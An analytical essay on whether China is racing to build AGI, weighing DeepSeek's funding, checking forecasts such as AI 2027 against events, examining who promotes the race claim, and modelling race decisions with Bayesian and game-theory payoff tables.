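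The state has since invested in DeepSeek. The national AI industry fund joined the company's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, in June 2026, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. That round alone raised more than three times what Transformer gives as Zhipu's total, so the comparison with Microsoft and OpenAI is already less lopsided. But the fund was one of several investors. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, more than anyone else, and the others included Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

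#### Does a company's aim count as Beijing's?

Liang's plans fit poorly with a race for lasting dominance. He intends to let anyone download even his strongest models, and he told investors that history would discard any company that tried to keep AI's benefits for itself. A developer who expected the first AGI to bring decisive power would be unlikely to give it to his rivals. Liang might stop releasing his models if he built one he considered dangerous or extremely valuable, but for now his plans are evidence against the dramatic version of claim 2.

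Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute who describes himself as an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. But he added that they see themselves as fast followers, leaving the Americans to solve the hard problems of safety and security and planning to build on the solutions. Such companies aren't racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, because they aren't trying to be first, though the distinction may not matter to an American laboratory with a rival six months behind it.

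People who say China isn't racing to build AGI usually point to its government, and people who say it is usually point to its companies, so both can be right about the evidence they cite. The US government has no national AGI project either, and Rendall and colleagues note that its repeated loosening of chip controls doesn't look like consistent racing. If having private laboratories with AGI ambitions is enough to put a country in a race, then both countries are in one, since China has DeepSeek and Alibaba, but neither is if a race requires the state to direct the effort.

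Claim 2 is about Beijing, so the government's behavior matters most. The companies' aims are still a warning, because they mean a Chinese leader who wanted to race would not have to start from nothing.

### How far to trust a published plan

A government could publish modest plans and hide an ambitious one. In January 1955, China decided to build an atomic bomb, and the five-year plan it approved that summer contained no hint of the project. Purchases of chips and electricity could reveal a large AGI project, but an early-stage one might leave few traces.

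Published Chinese plans are still useful evidence, because thousands of local officials and state banks treat them as instructions. If Beijing wanted provinces to pay for AGI research, it would have to tell them. The plans are therefore a good guide to where public money will go, but they show little of what a few people at the top have discussed.

People who believe in a race most often quote China's 2017 plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But the goal covers AI as a whole, including its use in factories, hospitals and city management, and the AI+ targets suggest that officials now measure success mainly by adoption.

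Official talk of superintelligence has grown, though most of it is about danger. On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion and that it doesn't include a call to slow down. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before American researchers' warnings drew attention in China that September. Leaders who believe AI could rapidly become much more powerful might decide to restrain it or to try to build it first.

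A change in diplomatic wording is weaker evidence. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence" in September, China's foreign ministry said it respected the term. This was politeness before a negotiation and doesn't show that China has a new aim.

Thompson concludes that the old certainty that China isn't interested in AGI is weakening. That seems right for the companies, but the evidence about the government has changed only a little.

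### Two forecasts that Beijing would wake up

Two widely read American works predicted a Chinese national effort. One was *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize AGI's importance, then make an extraordinary effort to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. Amadori and colleagues place him among believers in what they call the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first country to build superintelligence will overpower all others.

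Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario that they presented as their best guess. In it, China's leader prefers factories to software and distrusts technology companies until the middle of 2026, when hawks in the party change his mind. He then begins to nationalize AI research around DeepCent, a fictional company that stands in for DeepSeek.

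Both works therefore assumed that Beijing was not yet racing when they appeared. Aschenbrenner wrote "if and when the CCP mobilizes," and the Chinese leader in *AI 2027* at first thinks much as Sheehan says Xi does. They differ from the skeptics on whether Beijing will start racing.

| Forecast and due date | What it predicted | Events to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, no date | Beijing mobilizes the country for AGI | No public sign of a national project |
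| *Situational Awareness*, by mid-2026 | Key American breakthroughs on the way to AGI leak to Beijing | Many accusations of copying, no public proof that Beijing holds the secret methods |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power | About 10 percent of the capacity since 2022 |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | The best Chinese laboratory is about six months behind | Four to eight months on most measurements |
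| *AI 2027*, from mid-2026 | The state starts nationalizing AI research and makes companies share their methods | Companies still compete, and DeepSeek is preparing a stock-market listing |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | Nearly half of China's AI computing power, and over 80 percent of new chips, go to one group | No public sign, and DeepSeek is short of chips |
| *AI 2027*, by mid-2027 | The best researchers merge into one group | No sign so far |
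| *AI 2027*, early 2027 | Chinese spies steal a copy of the leading American model | Not due yet |

*AI 2027* was accurate about things outsiders can measure but did badly at predicting what Beijing would do. Judging by the May meeting, China's AI development is far less concentrated than it predicted. Industry estimates put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 800,000 AI chips, so DeepSeek's 20,000 can be only a few percent of China's total. Liang complained to his investors that too many Chinese companies were building large models and that scattered resources caused some waste. He expected the field to shrink, perhaps to two large companies and two small ones, because of falling profits rather than a state order.

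The national fund's investment in DeepSeek isn't strong evidence of the predicted takeover, because governments often invest in promising companies. DeepSeek's founder is also preparing to sell shares to the public, so he doesn't seem to expect nationalization. A defender of the forecast could still call the investment the first step of the takeover, since it came in mid-2026, on the predicted schedule.

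*AI 2027* gives no probabilities for individual events. Suppose a reader took it as a 60 percent forecast that nationalization would be under way by the end of 2026. Without a national project, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, and a skeptic's 5 percent forecast gets 0.0025. If a secret project later comes to light, the scores become 0.16 and 0.90. The skeptic's forecast has been much more accurate so far, but the discovery of a secret project would make it much less accurate than the other.

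Aschenbrenner's main prediction can't be scored because it has no date. His forecast of a leak was bolder because it set a window of 12 to 24 months, but outsiders can't check whether the leak happened. Distillation, the copying of a model's answers, doesn't count as such a leak because he meant the theft of unpublished training methods.

### How the claim spread

The American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published its plan for world leadership in AI. Transformer reports that in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that year, the defense contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Most people at the time were worried about China's general progress in AI, in fields such as facial recognition and weapons, rather than about AGI.

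The claim took its present form after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Some Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by the consultant Paul Triolo, traces part of this thinking to AI safety researchers, who had proposed limiting access to chips to prevent anyone from misusing AI. By 2022, officials were applying the proposal mainly to China.

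The clearest official proposal in either the United States or China for a national race to AGI came from a US commission that advises Congress on China. In November 2024, it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning again. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent a harmful distraction. David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. An official who defines winning this way is making a claim about market share and may not believe claim 2.

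Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." The history mostly supports his conclusion about that strong version of the story, but people elsewhere, including Kai-Fu Lee in Beijing, have promoted the broader idea of a contest.

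#### What the promoters wanted

Companies that wanted less regulation have found the claim useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of its users' data. He warned that American limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website included the claim that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was its focus on the largest models, so it is unclear how much the warnings about China mattered. In 2025 a group that Meta funds ran advertisements about the race while the group's head argued against state AI laws.

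Other companies wanted government money. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant only government money, since private AI investment in 2023 was about $67 billion in the United States and under $8 billion in China, according to Stanford's AI Index. Scale had won a Pentagon deal worth up to $249 million the year before. Palantir, whose chief executive has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT were also reasons to ask for more.

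OpenAI was one of the first to argue that China was racing to build AGI. According to a *New Yorker* report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch, but that is one person's reading of Altman's motive, and outsiders can't know what Altman had heard about China.

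Later events count against the claim. A Chinese project of that size would have been five years old when ChatGPT appeared, yet China's leading companies spent all of 2023 trying to match ChatGPT, so the project, if it existed, had produced little. OpenAI was still using the argument in 2025. In its comments on Trump's AI plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy it asked for, from faster data-center construction to looser copyright rules.

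Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. His investors could benefit if fear of China leads Washington to build more of them. But he published the essays first, and he probably believes the forecast he is betting on. Dario Amodei seems to have changed his mind or his priorities. In 2017 he warned that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes," and by 2025 he was arguing that democracies must stay ahead. Triolo quotes the early warning against him, but it could also show that he knows the risks and now fears a Chinese lead more.

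The claim that China is racing to build AGI has spread through both sincere belief and self-interest. Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which people with inside information and something to sell exaggerated foreign dangers. Many people now repeat the claim without having any stake in it. Thompson says that AI insiders have often told him "I'm not a China expert, but," and then defended American strategy with a statement about China.

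### Who gains when the race looks small

People who play down the race have interests too, and Nvidia has the most money at stake. When Washington banned sales of one of its chips to China in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. It calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks took a similar view and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips.

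But Nvidia doesn't deny the race. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win it, partly because of cheap Chinese energy and American regulation. So a chip seller can play down the danger when discussing exports and still stress the rivalry when discussing regulation.

Chinese officials have a clear motive to play down any pursuit of AGI, because talk of one gives Washington a reason to restrict chips. Beijing therefore gains if foreigners see Chinese AI as an industrial tool. Skeptics cite the planning agency's comparison of AI with electricity, which appeared in a party-controlled newspaper. This is stronger evidence than a press release for foreigners would be, because the paper's main readers are Chinese officials who will act on it. But it doesn't rule out a secret project, which no party newspaper would have announced.

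Chinese companies, by contrast, have a motive to overstate their pursuit of AGI, because promising it attracts investors in Beijing as it does in San Francisco. Zhipu has sold shares to the public, and DeepSeek plans to. Liang's words are somewhat more credible than most such promises, because he also told his audience that a full shift to making money was very far off.

Researchers and foundations that favor cooperation with China form a third group. They have a professional stake in whether Beijing is racing, because their proposals for joint safety rules look naive if it is. Ng's consultancy works on AI safety cooperation between China and other countries. Triolo advises companies on Chinese technology, and his clients gain from calmer relations. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued for years that a race would be dangerous, which gives him a reason to hope there isn't one.

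Transformer discloses more about its position than most of the others. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article draws on a paper she wrote with three others, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. The foundation is concerned with catastrophic risk, and the race claim is one of the main arguments against slowing AI down.

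But the same foundation also paid for research at Georgetown's CSET and at RAND, whose staff and ideas helped to shape the chip controls. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports it, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics could argue either that its money created the race claim or that it paid for the rebuttal, so readers can't tell from the grants alone which way an article will lean.

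### How much an interest should count

When someone with an interest makes a claim, the reader learns less, because the speaker would probably have said the same thing if it were false. Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has probability *p*. A speaker would make it with probability *a* if it were true and *b* if it were false. After hearing it, the reader should believe it with probability

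*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

A reader might start by giving claim 2 a 30 percent chance of being true. An independent analyst might say China is racing 80 percent of the time if it were, and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing that analyst say so should raise the reader's estimate to 63 percent. A contractor might say so 95 percent of the time if it were true, and 85 percent of the time if it weren't, so hearing it from the contractor should raise the estimate from 30 percent to only 32 percent.

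The contractor's statement barely changes the probability that the claim is true, and doesn't lower it below 30 percent. The evidence doesn't justify rejecting the claim because Palantir profits from it, or rejecting the skeptics because Nvidia agrees with them on chips. In the missile gap debate, the Army and the Navy had money at stake and turned out to be right.

How much to discount a claim for its source's interests also depends on the kind of claim. Anyone who reads Chinese can check whether the AI+ plan contains the term for AGI, so Transformer's funding is almost irrelevant there. The funding matters more for the article's judgment that the Five-Year Plan's cautious wording shows a government committed to no particular approach, because another reader could see the same wording as a first step. Wang's figure for Chinese spending can also be checked, if he says what it includes. Altman's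 claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project rested on his word alone, and he was asking for billions of dollars at the time.

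## Can forecasting a race help to cause one?

Even if Altman's story of a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project was false, a story like it could start a race. If Washington believed it and launched a crash program, Beijing would have a new reason to launch one too. A forecast that changes the outcome because people act on it is called self-altering.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He also gave the example of two nations that think war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own until war comes, and the people who predicted it cite it as proof that they were right. Merton called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy," a prediction that doesn't come true because people act on it. The bank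 might have survived, for example, if the rumor had led a regulator to lend it money.

International relations scholars know Merton's war example as the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. One state arms to protect itself, a rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and both can end up worse off although neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. This is hard to do with AI because hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American race narrative takes hold.

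### A race that neither side wanted

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. The table shows what one of them gains from each choice, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| Its choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so each country's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to race. If it puts that probability at *q*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. Racing is worth more when *q* is greater than one third.

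Suppose the true chance that the rival will race is 20 percent, but the country's analysts put it at 60 percent. At 60 percent, racing is worth 2.4 and holding back 1.6, so the country races. With the correct forecast it would have held back, since at 20 percent holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. The rival would probably have held back too, but now does better by racing. Each country gets 2, when both could have had 4 by holding back. The analysts can then point to the rival's new program as evidence that their forecast was right.

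If racing while the rival holds back is worth 5, the forecast no longer affects the decision. Racing then gets a country 5 rather than 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races. Racing is better at any value of *q*, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better intelligence about the rival's plans wouldn't prevent the race.

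### Which payoffs are realistic?

Much of the dispute over race claim 5, the forecast that whoever reaches decisive AI first will gain lasting dominance, is about whether a country gains more by racing while its rival holds back than it would if both held back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which it does, in their RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A 2026 forum post takes the opposing view in its title, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

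Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead is valuable because a country well ahead could use some of its lead to make AI safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

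Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would bring dominance. If AI improves in steps, a one-step lead might bring little, and dominance might require a lead of fifteen. A follower could also steal the leader's model, since companies can't yet keep out a determined state. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to equal the payoff for mutual restraint.

This change supports their case less than they suggest. In their revised table, racing alone and mutual restraint are each worth 3, racing together is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better whenever the rival races, so even a 1 percent chance that the rival will race favors racing. For the forecast to matter, racing alone must be worth less than mutual restraint, as in the first example.

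The most likely reason it would be worth less is that the racer might lose control of its own AI, with ruinous results for everyone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this risk for two states. They assume that a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and measure the harm from catastrophe, *C*, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

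In a simplified calculation, their argument depends on how likely and how harmful a loss of control is, and on how much the loser of the race keeps. Suppose that the loser gets nothing, that two states that both pause have an equal chance of eventually winning, and that a state that races alone always wins unless it loses control. Pausing is then worth 0.5 to each state. If the risk of losing control is 15 percent, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning. Pausing is better if *C* is greater than about 2.3. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the benefits, pausing is worth 0.65 and is better once *C* exceeds about 1.3. But if the risk is 5 percent and the loser gets nothing, *C* has to exceed 9.

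Human extinction would easily exceed all these thresholds, but a government that doubts the danger may put *C* near 1 and race. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. Most of this evidence comes from the West and reveals little about what leaders in Beijing believe, though *Qiushi*'s warning of an "intelligence explosion" suggests similar concern there. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Leonard Dung co-wrote all three papers that make this case, so they are not independent of one another. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, also finds that adding shared risks to the game could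 make cooperation possible.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. So a report that China is only 3 percent behind could encourage a race even if the figure measures the gap badly.

### Have race forecasts changed what governments do?

According to Biggs's chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if someone believes it and acts on it, the action makes it true, and a different belief would have led to a different result. Researchers can test this in schools by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils have great promise and then comparing those pupils' progress with their classmates', but they cannot randomly assign beliefs to superpowers. The evidence that Americans believed in a race and acted on that belief is fairly good,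 but the evidence that their actions made China race is weak.

#### In Washington

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) warned about China's progress and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, then joined the White House. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, counts him among the people whose work led to the October 2022 chip controls. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting there first.

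The forecast also affected debates on regulation. Abiri recounts that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in May 2025, and that supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China. Congress did not enact it.

Some of this would have happened without any forecast about China. Amadori and colleagues argue that the existing race to AGI is mostly among US companies, which would have competed anyway. Companies that wanted lighter regulation may also have used the forecast as a pretext. Biggs raises a similar doubt about Merton's main example, the exclusion of Black Americans from schools and unions, because white people's beliefs about them may have been an excuse for hostility. The chip controls are the best evidence that the forecast mattered, since they cost American chipmakers sales and are hard to explain without a fear of China.

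#### In Beijing

Chinese officials openly resented the controls. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must master high-end chips and basic software.

But Xi had called for China to take the lead in core AI technologies in October 2018, four years before the controls. American actions had influenced even that call, because Washington had temporarily cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts earlier that year for violating sanctions. The controls probably sped up an existing campaign for self-reliance, as Hass argues, but nobody can say by how much.

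The clearest natural experiment came in the summer of 2025, when Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. If China's policy had been purely defensive, it might have relaxed. Either Beijing wanted its own chips regardless, or the earlier controls had convinced it that it could never again rely on American ones. In the second case, the forecast would have had effects that a change in American policy couldn't quickly undo.

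Other Chinese actions are just as ambiguous. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-center project in the United States. That same month, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry over five years. Chinese authorities also told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States. Both actions could be responses to American racing, but a weak economy could explain the funding, and fear of leaks or arrests could explain the travel advice.

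Abiri sees a milder version of the American deregulation argument in Beijing, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a broad licensing requirement that was in the draft. He acknowledges that scholars have to infer Chinese leaders' motives from public statements and revised rules. Chinese companies, like American ones, had their own reasons to want looser rules.

#### After the 2025 AI Action Plan

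On July 23, 2025, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, whose first line describes AI as a race for global dominance. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organization, which became WAICO. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) quotes an analyst who concluded that two camps were forming.

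The Chinese plan can't have been written in three days, and the conference date was set long before. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, accepts that the timing may have been a coincidence. The American plan may have influenced how Li presented China's plan, but it can't have caused the plan itself. Xiao (2025), in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, treats the American plan as continuing Biden's aim of keeping the American lead, so at least one Chinese specialist did not see it as a sudden change that needed a quick response.

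The best evidence of an effect is one remark, reported secondhand. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was in Shanghai that week, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. A self-fulfilling forecast would work this way, by weakening the people on the other side who favor restraint. But a month later, China's cabinet issued the AI+ Initiative, which doesn't mention AGI, and by late 2026 Xi was asking for safeguards that Trump resisted. The race forecast has probably deepened the rivalry in claim 3, but there is no good public evidence that it has made claim 2 true by pushing Beijing into a race to AGI.

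### Which mistake costs more?

Supporters of racing can accept all this and still argue that assuming the worst is safer. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that an American pause would hand "an enormous advantage to China," and pointed to Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence. On this view, the United States wastes money and takes some avoidable risks if it wrongly assumes a race, but it might fall behind permanently if it wrongly assumes that China is holding back.

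In the first example, this reply is correct. A country that races when its rival would have held back gets 3 when it could have had 4, so the mistake costs 1. A country that holds back when its rival races gets 0 when it could have had 2, so that mistake costs 2. But the decision rule already allows for the difference. If wrongly assuming a race costs *A* and wrongly assuming restraint costs *B*, racing is better when the chance that the rival races exceeds

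*A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

That is why the threshold was one third and not one half. The table shows how it moves when the costs change.

| Situation | Cost of wrongly assuming a race | Cost of wrongly assuming restraint | Race if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Being left behind is ruinous (−10, not 0) | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| The rival answers racing with racing | 2 | 2 | 50% |
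| The rival does so, and a country left behind can partly catch up (1, not 0) | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The second row applies to someone who firmly believes claim 5, and there a small chance of a Chinese race justifies an American one. The third row adds the security dilemma. Wrongly assuming a race does more harm there, because the country's own racing starts the race it feared and leaves it with 2 instead of 4. In the fourth row, the follower can recover some ground, as Chinese companies repeatedly have. If a mutual race were as bad as being left behind, because either could end in a loss of control, restraint would be better unless a Chinese race were certain.

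The reply therefore needs evidence that being left behind is far worse than racing together. It also depends on the rival's decision being largely independent of one's own. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, racing advocates usually claim that China would race whatever Washington did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that scenario unrealistic.

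Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. The supposed missile gap helped to justify a large American build-up against a Soviet missile force that barely existed. But after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and secretly expanded its own program. The second mistake did the United States little harm, partly because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that paused its AI development would similarly lose less if it kept enough computing power and skilled people to restart quickly.

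Assuming the worst can also hide how much risk a government is accepting. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Schmidt and Wang had spent years urging Washington to compete harder with China.

### Scoring forecasts that people act on

A Brier score doesn't account for a forecast's effect on the event it predicts. Suppose the chance that Beijing starts a national AGI project by 2030 is 20 percent if Washington stays calm and 60 percent if it doesn't. If a forecaster whom officials believe says 60 percent, they become alarmed, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated. If the same forecaster says 20 percent, they stay calm, and that forecast is perfectly calibrated too. The forecaster's number changes the chance of a project, but neither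 score would show this.

A warning that helps prevent a race can make the forecast behind it score badly. If a 60 percent forecast of a race leads the two governments to negotiate, and the chance falls to 20 percent, the forecast's expected Brier score is (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, where lower is better. Someone who forecast 20 percent from the start and was ignored can expect 0.16. But anyone whose predicted race doesn't happen can claim that their warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence that officials changed course because of the warning and that the change made a race less likely.

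Alarm can make a forecast more or less likely to come true, depending on the claim. Alarm about Beijing's intentions tends to make claim 2 come true by giving China a reason to race. Alarm about China's abilities tends to keep claim 1 from coming true by leading Americans to spend more or restrict chip sales. Reassurance has the opposite effects. For example, an official who believes China is years behind may allow chip sales that help it catch up. If China hasn't become the main home of AI innovation by 2031, the NSCAI's forecast of a "reasonable chance" could have been too high, or it could have helped prevent that outcome.

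Conditional forecasts partly solve the problem because they state what the forecaster expects governments to do in different circumstances. A forecaster might give a 40 percent chance of a Chinese national project if Washington launches one and 15 percent if it doesn't. The 25-point difference may reflect an expectation that Beijing would react, but it isn't necessarily the effect of the American project. Washington might launch one because its spies had found evidence of a Chinese project, in which case the two would tend to occur together even if the American project didn't influence Beijing.

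Forecasters can learn more from smaller decisions that recur. Washington has changed its chip rules almost every year since 2022. Before each change, forecasters could have estimated the chance that Beijing would retaliate, subsidize its chipmakers or discourage purchases, with and without the change. A few dozen such forecasts would show who understands how China responds to American pressure, which is what a forecaster most needs to know to judge whether talk of a race will help start one.
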